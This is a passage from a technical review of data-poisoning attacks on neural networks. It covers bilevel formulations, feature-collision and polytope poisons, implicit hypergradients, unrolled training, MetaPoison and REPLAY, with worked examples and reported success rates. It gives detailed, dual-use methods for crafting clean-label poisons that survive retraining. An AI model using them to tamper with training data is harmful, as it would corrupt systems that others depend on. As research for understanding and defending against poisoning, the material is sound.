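# Data poisoning that survives retraining: bilevel and sharpness-aware methods, and the defences against them

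## The attacker's problem: choosing data before the model is trained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker who cannot touch the finished model adds or alters a few training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Attackers can do this because large training sets come from sources that nobody checks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) points to two public datasets, Open Images and Amazon Products, which contain about 9 million and 233 million scraped items, many from unknown sources. It also cites a survey of 28 organisations in which companies feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

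The attacker must prepare the poisoned examples before the victim starts training, and never sees the randomness or private settings of the training run. So a poison that works on the attacker's own copy of a model can fail on the victim's.

### Training and surrogate models

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as θ. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The parameters start at random values. Gradient descent then repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.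 Image classifiers are usually also trained on randomly shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of their training images, which is called data augmentation.

Attackers can run the training process themselves. They train a surrogate model to stand in for the unseen victim model while they make the poisons. Transfer is how well a poison works on a model from a training run that the attacker did not simulate.

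### Who controls what

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imagine a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can alter a small part of the training set. A person checks every image but notices nothing wrong, because the alterations are faint and the altered images are correctly labelled. The trained model does well on its validation tests and goes into service, and the attack has no visible effect until the system scans that bag.

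In the formal version, the attacker may change a fraction of the training images, usually less than 1% (the poison rate), and may change each pixel value only by a limited amount (the perturbation budget). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8. The attacker knows the victim's architecture, the layout of its network, but not its starting parameters, its batches or its random augmentations. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker also knows the clean training data and the training scheme, though their victims still start from fresh random parameters. They make these assumptions to measure the strongest threat, since attacks are much less effective when the attacker knows the victim only through surrogate models.

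The budget is meant to keep the poisons clean-label, so that each one still looks correctly labelled to a person. Without that condition the attack would be almost trivial, because the attacker could put the target image in the training set under the wrong label and let the network memorise it. Some published attacks do not meet the condition, despite claims that they do. When Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original experiments, they found that one method had made a cat unrecognisable and another, with a budget of 25.5/255, had produced a very noisy image of an aeroplane. They also found that the poison rate is a poor measure, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage still depends strongly on the size of the dataset.

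Attackers have three kinds of goal. A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on one test input, such as the bag, and leave its other behaviour unchanged. A backdoor attack aims at every input that carries a trigger, for example any person whose shirt bears a certain symbol. It can work on inputs the attacker could not foresee, but somebody has to add the trigger when the model is in use. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy, which a victim with some trusted test data will notice. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which for targeted attacks is normally the share of attempts in which the model gives the exact wrong class the attacker wanted. This is a stricter test than counting any misclassification.

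### The bilevel problem

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, put the attacker's task in one general form:

min over D_p of Q(θ*; D_T), subject to θ* = argmin over θ of L(θ; D_tr + D_p)

D_tr is the clean training set and D_p is the set of poisons. The plus sign means that the poisons replace the examples they were made from, so the dataset keeps its size. L is the average training loss on this mixed set, and "argmin" means the parameters at which L is smallest, so θ* is the trained model. D_T is the set of inputs the attacker cares about, and Q is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works. In a targeted attack, Q is the ordinary classification loss on D_T, computed with the attacker's label instead of the true one. In a backdoor attack, D_T contains images with the trigger. In an availability attack, Q falls as the model's accuracy falls.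 D_p must also stay within the poison rate and the perturbation budget.

This is a bilevel optimisation problem because the outer problem (choosing D_p) depends on the solution of an inner problem (training θ). Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The problem is hard because D_p does not appear in the attacker's objective, Q. The poisons affect Q only through θ*, so the attacker has to know how changing the data changes θ*. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model, avoid this difficulty because the model is already fixed.

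### One dataset, many trained models

The formula treats θ* as the only solution to training. A neural network usually has more parameters than training examples. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) note in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that in this case infinitely many parameter settings typically reach the lowest possible loss. Most bilevel algorithms nevertheless come with proofs that assume a unique inner solution.

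Two parameters are enough to see the trouble. Take the training loss

L(θ1, θ2) = (θ1 + θ2 − 1)²

which is zero everywhere on the line θ1 + θ2 = 1. Its derivative with respect to either parameter is 2(θ1 + θ2 − 1), so every gradient step moves both parameters by the same amount and the difference θ1 − θ2 never changes. From (0, 0), gradient descent with small steps slides up the diagonal to (0.5, 0.5). From (1, 0) the loss is already zero, the gradient vanishes and the parameters stay where they are. Now let the attacker's objective be Q = 1 − θ2. It equals 0.5 after the first run and 1 after the second, although both runs trained perfectly. The starting point made the difference here, but the optimiser can do it too: one that takes larger steps in θ2 than in θ1 would go from (0, 0) to another point on the line.

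For a real network the things the attacker does not know include:

- the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and the augmentations
- the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs
- the kind of augmentation
- the architecture, which changes the parameter space itself

Together they make up retraining uncertainty, which can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two well-known attacks at success rates of 92% and 88%, under conditions close to those in the original papers. When the victim trained with SGD and ordinary data augmentation, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. The success rate of a backdoor method fell from 69% on an older architecture to as low as 18% on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

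Bilevel theory has two classical ways to handle ties among inner solutions. S(D_p) denotes the set of all parameters that minimise the training loss on the poisoned data.

- Optimistic: min over D_p of the *minimum* of Q(θ; D_T) over θ in S(D_p)
- Pessimistic: min over D_p of the *maximum* of Q(θ; D_T) over θ in S(D_p)

The optimistic attacker assumes that the victim's training will reach the solution that is best for the attack, while the pessimistic attacker prepares for the worst one. If both parameters in the small example must lie between 0 and 1, the optimist plans for (0, 1), where Q is 0, and the pessimist plans for (1, 0), where Q is 1. Training that starts from (0, 0) reaches neither of these points.

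The pessimistic version seems right for an attacker who cannot see the training run. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) describes its solutions as robust when the lower level is unpredictable. But the pessimistic version is much harder to solve, because the attacker must track the worst inner solution for every candidate D_p. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that this turns two levels into three, whereas the optimistic version collapses to a single level under suitable convexity conditions. Researchers have also studied the pessimistic problem less, according to *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026). The optimistic version is still difficult, since neural-network losses are not convex. Even with a convex inner problem, the outer objective can jump as the outer variable changes unless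 the inner problem is strongly convex, as Solla and Royset (2026) point out in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*.

Vicol and colleagues raise a different objection, that neither version describes the solutions that common gradient methods reach. Gradient descent favours some inner solutions over others, and in the small example it stops at the point on the line nearest to where it began. The victim does not search S(D_p) for the model that hurts the attacker most. A large network can probably fit every poison and still classify the target correctly. If so, the full worst case is bad for the attacker whatever the poisons are, and the attacker cannot use it to choose them. The attacker needs a narrower set of models to plan for.

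### Attacks that assume frozen features

One family of attacks avoids most of this problem by assuming that the victim trains very little of the network. In fine-tuning, the victim adapts a network that someone else has trained to a new task, often freezing every layer but the last. The frozen layers act as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), and the victim trains only a linear classifier on top. An attacker with the same extractor can compute any image's features exactly, and those features do not change when the victim trains.

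Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this for an attack they named feature collision. With f for the extractor, t for the target image and b for a base image from the class that the attacker wants the model to output, the poison is

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison looking like the base image b, and β sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates a gradient step on the first term with a step that moves the poison back towards b. A person labels the resulting image as the base class. Fitting that label shifts the victim classifier's decision boundary (the surface that separates one class from another) to include the poison in the base class, which can also bring in the target because its features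 are so close.

In a test on classifying dogs and fish, all 1,099 attacks succeeded with a single poisoned example each, and test accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate to the last layer having more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), which meant it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

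A poison that collides with the target in one extractor's feature space may not collide with it in another's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore use a weaker condition. Their convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs, with non-negative weights that sum to one. They prove that this holds exactly when every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class puts the target there too. A linear classifier assigns a class wherever that class's score is higher than every other class's. Each comparison limits the class to one side of a flat boundary, and a region formed this way contains every such weighted average of its points. Conversely, if the target lies outside the shape that the poisons span, a flat boundary separates it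 from all of them, so some linear classifier puts it in a different class.

For the last layer, this means the target receives the poisons' label whichever inner solution the victim reaches, as long as the classifier fits the poisons. The guarantee depends on the victim's features, though, and an attacker who doesn't know the extractor can only approximate them with surrogate networks. Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates from six architectures, and randomly switched off parts of each network while making the poisons to get more variety. With five poisons in a fine-tuning set of 500 images, the attack succeeded about half the time or more on most victims, whereas feature collision never passed 50%.

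In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that the convex polytope objective stops improving once the target is just inside the polytope, where a small change in the extractor can push it out again. They fixed all the weights at 1/k for k poisons, which draws the target towards the centre. This also removes the slowest part of the computation, so 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. A variant that averages over several random dropout draws raised success by about 7 percentage points on frozen extractors. But when the surrogates and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

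The dependence on known features is clearest in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which gives the attacker a single model. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, when the victim used that same model as a frozen feature extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues reran the poisons on an extractor with the same architecture but different trained weights, and success fell to 10%. On other architectures it was 6–9%. When the victim trained every layer from scratch, the success rate was 2.33%.

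Shafahi and colleagues had already found why retraining every layer defeats a collision. When they trained the whole network on a single poison, the early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed in the target's class and the decision boundary barely moved. The collision had exploited a flaw in the extractor, and training on the correctly labelled poison repaired it. To get round this, they blended a faint copy of the target into 50 poisons, which raised success to about 60%, but that network started from pre-trained weights and trained for only ten more epochs at a very low learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also found that poisons built on last-layer features almost never worked when the victim fine-tuned all its layers. Poisons built on several layers at once succeeded more than 60% of the time when the victim's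 architecture was among the attacker's surrogates.

When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker cannot rely even on a pre-trained starting point. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues trained randomly initialised victim models for 160 epochs, and neither feature collision nor bullseye polytope succeeded more than 3.7% of the time at any poison rate or budget they tried.

Bullseye polytope does sometimes work against models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that it succeeded in 66–69% of from-scratch runs on the easiest targets, which clean models often get wrong during training anyway, and in 0–3% on middling and hard ones. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it succeeded 44% of the time in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, more often than an attack designed for training from scratch. TinyImageNet's smaller classes, with 500 training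 images each against CIFAR-10's 5,000, may partly explain this result. Aghakhani and colleagues observed in their fine-tuning experiments that the attack fails mainly when the victim's data contains images of the target's true class close to the target.

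## Implicit differentiation: trained parameters as a function of the data

An attacker can use implicit differentiation to calculate how a small change to a poison would change the trained parameters θ*. The method relies on the gradient of the training loss being zero at a minimum, so the attacker needs the final parameters but not the steps that training took to reach them.

### The formula and a small example

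Write z for the data the attacker can change, such as the pixel values of one poison, and L(θ, z) for the training loss. At the trained parameters,

∇θL(θ*(z), z) = 0

If z changes slightly and the victim trains to the new minimum, the gradient is zero there as well. So the direct effect of the new data on the gradient must cancel the effect of the parameters moving in response.

∂²L/∂θ∂z + H · dθ*/dz = 0

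H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ*/dz = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂z

The same push from the data moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is flat. The chain rule then gives the implicit hypergradient, which is the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the data:

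dQ/dz = −(∇θQ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂z

The formula holds only if the parameters are at an optimum of the training loss, the loss has continuous second derivatives, and the Hessian is invertible, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*).

A one-parameter model that predicts y = θx, trained by minimising ½ Σ(θx − y)², meets all of these conditions. The best parameter is θ* = Σxy / Σx², so the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give θ* = 5/5 = 1. Adding the poison point (1, −1) moves θ* to 4/6.

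With the poison included, H is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The mixed derivative with respect to the poison's label y_p is the negative of the poison's input, or −1, so the formula gives dθ*/dy_p = −(1/6)(−1) = 1/6. The closed form, θ* = (5 + y_p)/6, has the same derivative.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to predict 0 at x = 3, so that Q = ½(3θ)². At θ = 4/6 the derivative of Q with respect to θ is 6, and dQ/dy_p is 6 × 1/6 = 1. Lowering y_p therefore reduces Q, and at y_p = −5 the parameter reaches 0. The attacker could take this whole step at once because the derivative of θ* with respect to y_p is 1/6 everywhere. The derivative with respect to the poison's input x_p, however, is −7/18 at x_p = 1 and changes as x_p moves. Attackers usually face a changing derivative like this one, so they take small steps and retrain their own copy of the model along the way.

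### Support vector machines and influence functions

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used this idea. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places its decision boundary to leave a wide margin between two classes. Its loss has a kink, so the formula above does not apply directly, and the paper instead differentiates the conditions that hold at the SVM's optimum. These conditions divide the training points into those exactly on the margin, those that violate it, and those safely outside it, which have no effect on the boundary. As long as no point changes group, the boundary moves smoothly as the poison changes, and inverting a small matrix gives the derivative.

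Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 training images. Each poison started as an image from one class labelled as the other, and the algorithm then adjusted its pixels to raise the error on a validation set. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label means the attack was not clean-label, although a 7 labelled as a 1 did come to look more like a 1. The attacker also knew the training data, which they call generally unrealistic. The SVM's training problem is convex, so the random seed, the main source of trouble with neural networks, hardly matters.

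Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached the same derivative using a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training example z counted slightly more in the loss, and is given by −H⁻¹∇θL(z, θ*). They mainly wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. When they instead calculated the effect of changing an example's pixels, they obtained the implicit hypergradient.

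They used it to attack a classifier of dogs and fish with 1,800 training images. For each of the 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they looked for a change to the training set that would flip the prediction. Changing one training image flipped 57% of the predictions, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. The changes were too small to see, and each poisoned image rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so saving it as an 8-bit image would have erased the poison.

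These high success rates come from a setting that favours the attacker. Koh and Liang froze every layer of the network but the last, so retraining was equivalent to logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss. As with feature collision, the attacker knew the feature extractor exactly. A pixel change too small to see moved the poison's features about as far as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class.

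### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. But the attacker needs only the product v = H⁻¹∇θQ, which they can reuse for every poison. Multiplying the Hessian by a given vector takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require storing the matrix, so attackers can approximate v in several ways.

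Conjugate gradient solves Hv = ∇θQ by minimising ½vᵀHv − vᵀ∇θQ over v, which works provided that H is positive definite. Each iteration needs one Hessian-vector product. An exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters, so attackers stop much earlier.

The Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum:

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

where I is the identity matrix. With a single parameter and curvature 0.5, the true inverse is 2 and the first three terms give 1.75. With curvature 0.01, the true inverse is 100 and three terms give only 2.97. So a short series is worst in flat directions, where the parameters respond most to the data. Koh and Liang used a faster version that estimates H from one random training example at a time.

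Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) simplifies the matrix itself. It treats each layer separately and usually starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. It approximates each layer's block as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million, and inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of the whole approximated block.

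Liao and colleagues compared these methods on linear regression with 100 examples and 500 parameters. Ten iterations of conjugate gradient left an error of about 8%, fifty Neumann terms left about 14%, and KFAC left less than 1%. But the test favours KFAC, because its structure matches the Hessian of a linear model exactly and only approximates that of a deep network.

### Poisoning whole networks

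*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses the implicit hypergradient for availability attacks on networks in which every layer is trained. It treats poisoning as a leader–follower game and solves it by total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The attacker takes one step along the hypergradient, computed with conjugate gradient, and the simulated victim then takes 20 ordinary training steps. This repeats for 200 epochs. The attacker trains a second network to turn clean images into poisons, so it can make tens of thousands at once instead of adjusting each one separately.

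Simulating the victim's response was essential to the attack. On a three-layer network trained on MNIST, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean training set, the attack lowered accuracy by 1.50 percentage points. When the simulated victim took no training steps, accuracy fell by only 0.02 points.

In the main tests, the victim trained from scratch on the finished poisons. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.29 points for a small convolutional neural network (CNN, a standard type of image classifier) and by 5.54 points for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours on eight processors. The poisons had no fixed perturbation budget, although those made against networks looked much like the originals. Lu and colleagues also reran the SVM attack on larger training sets and found that it weakened as the set grew, even with the proportion of poisons fixed at 3%.

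Transfer between models on MNIST was uneven. Poisons made against logistic regression cost the two neural networks at most 0.27 points. Poisons made against the CNN cost logistic regression 3.22 points and the three-layer network 1.47, about as much as or more than poisons made for those models. A more complex surrogate seems to help here, though this is a comparison of only three small models. (A later attack, Gradient Cancelling, uses the same zero-gradient condition but chooses the target parameters first.)

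Liao and colleagues replaced conjugate gradient with KFAC in this attack, again with 3% poisons and a victim that retrained on them:

| Victim | Data | Accuracy lost, TGDA | Accuracy lost, KFAC | Attack time, TGDA | Attack time, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 2.78 points | 5.40 points | 0.7 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Small fully connected network | MNIST | 1.48 points | 3.99 points | 7.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
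| Small CNN | CIFAR-10 | 2.04 points | 3.44 points | 21.5 hours | 6.2 hours |

KFAC was stronger and faster in every case, but the largest model attacked was a CNN with two convolutional layers, which reached only 64.3% accuracy on clean data. Liao and colleagues also used KFAC on ResNet-18 and on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, but only for other tasks, such as down-weighting mislabelled training examples. Their figures for TGDA on CIFAR-10 are lower than those of Lu and colleagues, whose CNN had a higher clean accuracy, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

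### Linear regression, where the conditions hold

The formula works best for linear regression, particularly with the usual penalty on large weights. The loss is smooth, and the penalty adds curvature in every direction, so the Hessian is invertible and there is exactly one optimum. Two victims who train to convergence on the same data therefore get the same model, whatever their random seeds.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They note that the leading earlier attacks on regression use implicit differentiation, which takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train the model to convergence for each hypergradient. They instead backpropagate through a shortened training run, which is called unrolling. When there is a single optimum, unrolling approximates the same derivative.

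Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the victim's defence. The attack therefore balances raising the model's prediction error against keeping the poisons close enough to normal data to escape detection. At the stealthiest setting they tested, most of the defences made the model's predictions worse than no defence at all, because they discarded good data along with, or instead of, the poisons. This attacker has to worry about how the victim cleans the data, but hardly at all about the randomness of training.

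### Why one optimum says little about a deep network

Deep networks do not meet the conditions for the classical formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that they have many optima, and that training normally stops at parameters that are not exactly at any of them. The Hessian is then singular (it has no inverse) or the loss curves downwards in some directions, and the formula is undefined. For example, the Hessian of the two-parameter loss (θ1 + θ2 − 1)² has no inverse because the loss is constant along the line of solutions.

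The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction, often with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. Damping also changes what the formula estimates. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the damped formula estimates the response of a model that is penalised for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. In effect, it predicts what would happen if training continued from the attacker's current model.

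A poisoner needs to know what happens when the victim retrains from scratch. Suppose the data sets the constant z in the two-parameter loss (θ1 + θ2 − z)², and the attacker's objective is still Q = 1 − θ2. Raising z from 1 to 1.1 moves each parameter by 0.05, as the formula predicts with very light damping, and lowers Q by 0.05. Starting from (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) raises Q by 0.5, ten times as much, but the formula has no term for the starting point. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found something similar in real networks, where the starting parameters affect the trained model more than the influence of the data does.

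Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a CNN by removing training examples one at a time, and the predicted changes in loss correlated strongly with the actual ones (0.86). The test was limited because the network had only 2,616 parameters and they retrained it from its already trained parameters, so they did not measure the effect of a new initialization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

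Lu et al. and Liao et al. both used the hypergradient to make poisons that lowered the accuracy of retrained victim networks. These were availability attacks, whose success is measured by errors over thousands of test images, so some of the differences between training runs may average out. A targeted attack, by contrast, depends on one image, and a different seed can be enough to move that image across the decision boundary.

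## Backpropagating through training steps: unrolling and metagradients

Unrolling treats training as one long calculation and differentiates through it. It doesn't require training to end at a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible, so it suits deep networks better than the implicit hypergradient does. But the attacker has to work back through every step of a training run, and the derivative holds only for that run, which the victim will not repeat.

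### The backward recurrence

Write s_t for the state of training after t steps. With plain SGD the state is just the parameters, and other optimisers add running averages of past gradients. Each step computes a new state from the old one and the data:

s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)

As before, z is the data the attacker can change. The function h_t has a subscript because the batch and the learning rate differ from step to step. After T steps the attacker's objective is Q(s_T). Let λ_t be the derivative of Q with respect to the state at step t, which measures how much a small nudge to the state at that point would change the final result. The chain rule gives

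λ_T = ∂Q/∂s_T

λ_t = λ_{t+1} · ∂h_t/∂s_t

dQ/dz = Σ λ_{t+1} · ∂h_t/∂z, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

The attacker computes λ_T and then works backwards, adding up the data's direct effect on each step. This is ordinary backpropagation with training steps in place of network layers. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel of every poison.

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, with training points (1, 1) and (2, 2), a poison at (1, y_p) and a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step replaces θ with 0.4θ + 0.1(5 + y_p). At y_p = −1, two steps from θ = 0 give 0.4 and then 0.56. The attacker's objective is ½(3θ)², so λ_2 = 9 × 0.56 = 5.04, and the second step contributes 5.04 × 0.1 = 0.504 to the hypergradient. Going back one step multiplies λ by 0.4, so the first step contributes 0.202. The total is about 0.71, whereas the implicit formula gave exactly 1 for a fully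 trained model.

The gap shrinks quickly with more steps. The derivative of θ with respect to y_p is 0.14 after two steps and 0.165 after five, compared with 1/6 at the optimum. More generally, near a minimum with a fixed, invertible Hessian and a small enough learning rate, the unrolled sum is a scaled Neumann series that converges to the implicit hypergradient.

Unrolling also gives a derivative where the implicit formula has none, as with the two-parameter loss from the previous section. It gives the same derivative from both starting points, (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it solves the problem of the singular Hessian but not that of the unknown starting point.

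### Storing the run or reversing it

In a neural network, the derivatives of h_t depend on the state s_t, and the backward pass needs these states in the reverse of the order in which training produced them. The simplest solution is to store every state, but memory use then grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a network with a million parameters at four bytes each, 10,000 states take up 40 gigabytes. With a billion parameters, they would take up 40 terabytes. Storing the intermediate values inside each step would require additional memory.

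*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) avoids most of this storage by running SGD with momentum (a running average of gradients) exactly in reverse. The algorithm stores only the information that rounding would otherwise destroy. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, this cuts memory use by a factor of 200.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to poisoning. The attacker trains a surrogate model for a limited number of steps, between 60 and 200 in most of the experiments. The algorithm then retraces those steps backwards by adding the gradients back to the parameters, accumulating the hypergradient as it goes. It optimizes one poison at a time. Each poison starts as a copy of a training example with the wrong label, so the attack is not clean-label.

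The attack worked on small models. With 100 training emails and poisons making up about 15% of the data, it raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. Ten poisons among 1,000 handwritten digits raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, but raised that of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters only slightly. Poisons made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

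Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning, but their experiment used very few poisons, and they called it a proof of concept.

### MetaPoison: two steps from many starting points

Three years later, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) offered a different explanation in *MetaPoison*. They found that poisons made with a single surrogate overfit to that network's parameters at that epoch, and fail to steer a newly initialised network. Their attack therefore uses 24 surrogates of the same architecture at different stages of training, and unrolls only two training steps from each.

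The attack works as follows:

1. Start 24 surrogates from different random parameters and train them for different numbers of epochs, so that together they cover the whole course of training.
2. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for two SGD steps on data that includes the current poisons, and measure the attacker's loss on the target image.
3. Average the 24 losses, backpropagate through the two steps to the pixels of the poisons, and adjust the poisons within the perturbation budget.
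4. Train each original surrogate for one more epoch without the poisons. Any surrogate that has reached the final epoch starts again from new random parameters.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 sixty times. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 and also shift the image's colours slightly.

Two training steps can hardly change a network's prediction, and during the attack the surrogates' average loss never fell far enough for the target to be misclassified. But the victim trains on the poisons in every epoch, so their small effects add up. The surrogate loss is therefore a poor predictor of whether the attack will succeed. In one test it levelled off after about 25 rounds, while the poisons kept getting more effective against fully trained victims for up to 200 rounds.

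One unrolled step was too few, two to nine worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps capture most of the gradient and that numerical errors build up over longer unrolls. They also think the exact gradient for one arbitrary run would fit that run too closely.

Excluding surrogate training, each poison takes 5,760 forward and backward passes, compared with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for feature collision. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set, takes about six hours on one GPU.

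### Success on new training runs

In the main test, the victim trained from scratch for 200 epochs with the same architecture and settings as the surrogates. Huang and colleagues attacked ten target images in each pair of classes and trained six victims with different seeds on each set of poisons. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature collision never succeeded. The attack's success rate fell sharply when the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%. When the victim instead fine-tuned a pre-trained network that the attacker also had, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100% success rate.

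They then changed the victim's batch size and learning rate and added ordinary data augmentation. Each change reduced the poisons' success somewhat, but not drastically. Poisons made on ResNet20, a small residual network, succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures. But poisons made on VGG13, one of those two, did poorly on ResNet20. VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature to a standard range across the batch, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this layer may help the attacker find poisons that generalise.

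The hardest test was Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hid its architecture and training procedure. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned copies of CIFAR-10 and trained 20 models. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the attack succeeded a little over 15% of the time, which is a real effect even though most attempts failed.

The victim models in the from-scratch experiments were also easier to attack than a well-trained classifier. By default they used no data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and the ResNet20 models reached only about 80% accuracy on clean validation images.

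The random seed could decide whether an attack succeeded, even with everything else fixed. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 victim models at each of three poison rates, always with the same image of a bird as the target. None of the unpoisoned models classified the bird as a dog, but nearly all did at a poison rate of 5%. At 0.5%, the models' outputs for the bird clustered around the decision boundary, so the same poisons worked with some seeds and failed with others. Success rates also varied widely among 20 target images of aeroplanes.

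### What averaging covers

An attacker who uses many surrogates is minimising an average:

min over D_p of E_ω[ Q(θ_ω(D_p); D_T) ]

where ω stands for the random choices in a training run and θ_ω(D_p) for the model that the run produces. This objective lies between the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the bilevel problem. It plans for the runs that training tends to produce, and gives little weight to a rare bad one.

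The gradient from any one surrogate has a part that would help against most networks and a part specific to that surrogate. If the surrogates are independent, averaging over M of them preserves the shared part and divides the variance of the specific part by M. Huang and colleagues' results fit this account. Poisons made with one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters helped less, raising the success rate over 100 victims from 51% to 60%.

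Averaging over surrogates accounts only for the ways in which those surrogates differ. In MetaPoison they share an architecture, an optimiser and a learning rate, so the attack did not optimise for its success on other architectures. Each surrogate also trains on the poisons for at most two steps, so the simulation omits how a network adapts to them over 200 epochs. That kind of adaptation defeated feature collision when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer.

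A good average can also include many failures. A 60% success rate may be of little use to an attacker who gets one chance at one victim. The attacker could add surrogates with other architectures and training recipes, but each one requires more computation, which is one reason for the interest in sharpness-aware methods.

### REPLAY: differentiating through a whole run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead made it practical to differentiate through a full training run. They use "metagradient" for the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any choice made before training, such as the data or the learning-rate schedule. When that choice is the training data, the metagradient is the hypergradient.

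The REPLAY algorithm saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the states in between when the backward pass needs them. This works because the attacker controls the surrogate's training run and can reproduce those states by restarting from a checkpoint with the same batches in the same order.

REPLAY saves its checkpoints in a tree. It divides the training run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. The backward pass starts with the last segment, so REPLAY reruns that segment and divides it into k smaller ones, again saving the state at the start of each. It repeats this on the last smaller segment until it reaches single steps. Once the backward pass has used a segment, REPLAY discards its states and moves to the previous one.

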